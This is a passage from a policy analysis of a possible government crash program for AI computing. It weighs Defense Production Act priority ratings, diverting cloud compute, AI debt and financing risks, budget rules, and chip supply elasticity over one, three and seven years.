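Ratings could do more for power equipment. If a data center full of chips is waiting for a transformer, a rated order for one can bring all those chips into use, even though the total number of transformers in the country stays the same and perhaps a housing development has to wait for its own. Ratings can raise AI output this way whenever other industries have the missing part.

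Officials have been extending these powers. In December 2026, a Department of the Interior rule, *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), set up procedures for that department to issue rated orders for energy, as the Department of Energy already could. Before Interior uses its special authority to maximize domestic energy supplies, it must find that the materials are scarce and essential and that the goal "cannot reasonably be accomplished" without the order. It must make similar findings before it can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market.

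Berg and Ho suggest that the government could requisition electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. The original act allowed requisitioning, but the three titles still in force cover only priorities and allocations, financial incentives and general provisions. The government would probably have to allocate the power instead, and utilities could challenge its findings in court.

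The committee's bill would limit priority ratings to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, which might be enough to allow rated orders for turbines and transformers, but a rated order for AI chips might need a new declaration. If officials gave every data center a top rating, the ratings would stop being useful, as they did in 1942.

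### Moving chips may be enough

According to the supply argument, state money would mostly move chips between users, but a government that wants the largest possible training run may not mind. It could rent computers from cloud companies, place rated orders for their services or pay developers to merge their efforts.

Using a company's computers for a crash program would displace the work they were already doing. Dean projected that in 2027 a leading AI company would use about 20 percent of its computing for training runs, 20 percent for serving customers and 35 percent for research experiments, with most of the rest generating training data. To use everything for a single run, as Berg and Ho assume, the company would have to stop serving customers for 100 days and postpone the experiments that help it decide how to train the model. A government that left customers and experiments alone could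 take only about half of the company's computing, and much of that would already be in use for developing the next model.

Companies that lost customers would also lose revenue they use to buy more chips. A government that gathered computers for a few months might slow private investment for years, especially if companies expected it to happen again. A smaller project that paid market rates for computing would do less damage.

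### When money could become the limit

Money can run short even when order books are full. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026, every one of the five big investors except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Stockholders took fright at the end of October, partly because of this spending, and companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day.

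Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. The Bank of England estimated that bonds issued by the largest cloud companies for AI would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expected these companies' financing needs to grow further in 2027. The industry as a whole, including chipmakers and data center operators, was borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt by the start of October.

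Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank of England put six companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. This is how much they have promised to pay before they know what AI will earn, not an estimate of losses.

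The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. It also thought demand for capital from AI companies might be raising interest rates around the world. Rising government debt also reduced governments' ability to respond to future shocks.

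If lenders lost confidence, the limit could shift from supply to money within months. Suppose companies halved their spending from 100 to 50 and chipmakers kept their prices the same. Half of the factories' capacity would be idle, and a government with 50 to spend could buy 50 chips without taking any from other users. During the boom, with a supply elasticity of 0.25, the same 50 added only 8 chips to total output. Government money would therefore add the most chips when private spending had fallen sharply. But a financial crisis that stopped AI companies from borrowing might also raise the government's borrowing costs.

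American budget law can itself limit the money available. As of December 5, 2026, federal agencies were operating under a continuing resolution that runs through December 11. Smith (2026) explains in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the resolution bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. It also bars the military from producing new items, raising production rates beyond what 2026 funding can support, and making certain new multiyear purchases. Even with willing suppliers, a crash program could not begin under these rules unless Congress made an exception.

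Congress can make exceptions quickly. The same resolution allows up to $2.85 billion for national security systems and extra money for submarines already under construction. Repeating the decision each year is harder. The Department of Defense requested about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act programs in fiscal 2027, and the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. The request is less than 4 percent of what the five AI companies planned to invest in 2026.

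A chipmaker has to discount a government promise that depends on future appropriations. If Congress votes for $50 billion of purchases a year but the company sees an even chance that a later Congress will cancel them, it may build as if the promise were worth half as much. Appropriating all the money at the start would make the promise more convincing, but would leave a large balance unspent for years.

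### Researchers and experiments

Even a project with plenty of money and chips may have to wait for people and experiments. A government can outbid companies for experienced AI researchers, but in the short run this mostly moves them between employers and raises their pay, as Goolsbee found with scientists in general. The government cannot use priority ratings to recruit them, because the Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts.

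Merging several companies' teams would also take time, because engineers who have spent years on one company's chips and software would have to learn another's before they could work on a common system. Berg and Ho based their hardware estimate on Nvidia chips and left out Google's own processors, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

Some of the experiments have to happen one after another. Before a very large training run, developers test their methods on smaller ones to find problems that appear only as the model grows. Berg and Ho mention these "derisking runs" as a possible reason why GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, took more time and work than expected. The run Berg and Ho propose would use about 500 times as much computing as the largest one at the time. If developers increased the scale tenfold every six months, they would need about 16 months to reach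 that size, even if all the chips arrived on the first day.

Developers could skip steps and accept a greater risk of failure, as the Army did when it bought an unproven process for making shell bodies. They could also test several methods at once, which would use more chips but save time. But they cannot study the results of a training run before it finishes.

AI systems may relieve the shortage of researchers. Dean expected leading companies to automate much of their research in 2027, using a small share of their computing to run the AI researchers and a much larger share to run experiments. If that happens, a program's shortage could shift from people to chips.

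### One year, three years and seven years

For a one-year program starting at the end of 2026, supply is the main limit on adding computers. Factories have already scheduled most of their 2027 output, so a supply elasticity of perhaps 0.25 seems reasonable. Another $414 billion would mostly raise prices or lengthen the queue. The government could run a much larger project by gathering existing computers, and priority ratings for transformers and other power equipment might bring some idle chips into use. It would first need approval from Congress to start the program.

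Over three years, to the end of 2029, money can do more if the government commits it early. Packaging lines could expand well before then, and TSMC expects to have four more 3-nanometer fabs in production by the middle of 2028. TSMC will open those fabs with or without a government program, so their output is not a benefit of the program. A government guarantee in early 2027 could add packaging and memory plants, help equip finished buildings with tools, and persuade ASML's suppliers to expand. An entirely new fab might miss the deadline, as might a power plant whose turbine is still in GE Vernova's queue. A reasonable guess for the elasticity is 1, which would make about half of the state's chips additional.

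After seven years, in late 2033, today's order books will matter much less because industry will have had time to build fabs, expand the factories that make their tools, and train engineers and electricians. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* estimates that a large TSMC fab costs around $20 billion, that making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of them, and that the total could exceed $1 trillion with packaging and memory included. It also estimates that 100 GW of gas power would need about $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. The turbines would be harder to get than the gas, but seven years is long enough to build more turbine factories.

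Over that period, money could well become the tighter limit. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting the largest cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year after that until 2030. If private spending levels off like this while factories keep expanding, a government buyer would find suppliers looking for orders. Such forecasts have often been too low during the boom, but they also assume no financial crisis interrupts it.

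Raising that spending by half would cost the government about $600 billion a year, or roughly 2 percent of 2025 GDP. That is about two and a half times Apollo's peak share of GDP, and Congress would have to keep it up for years. Congress would also have to make the first large commitments in 2027, when they would produce few extra chips and look like a waste of money.
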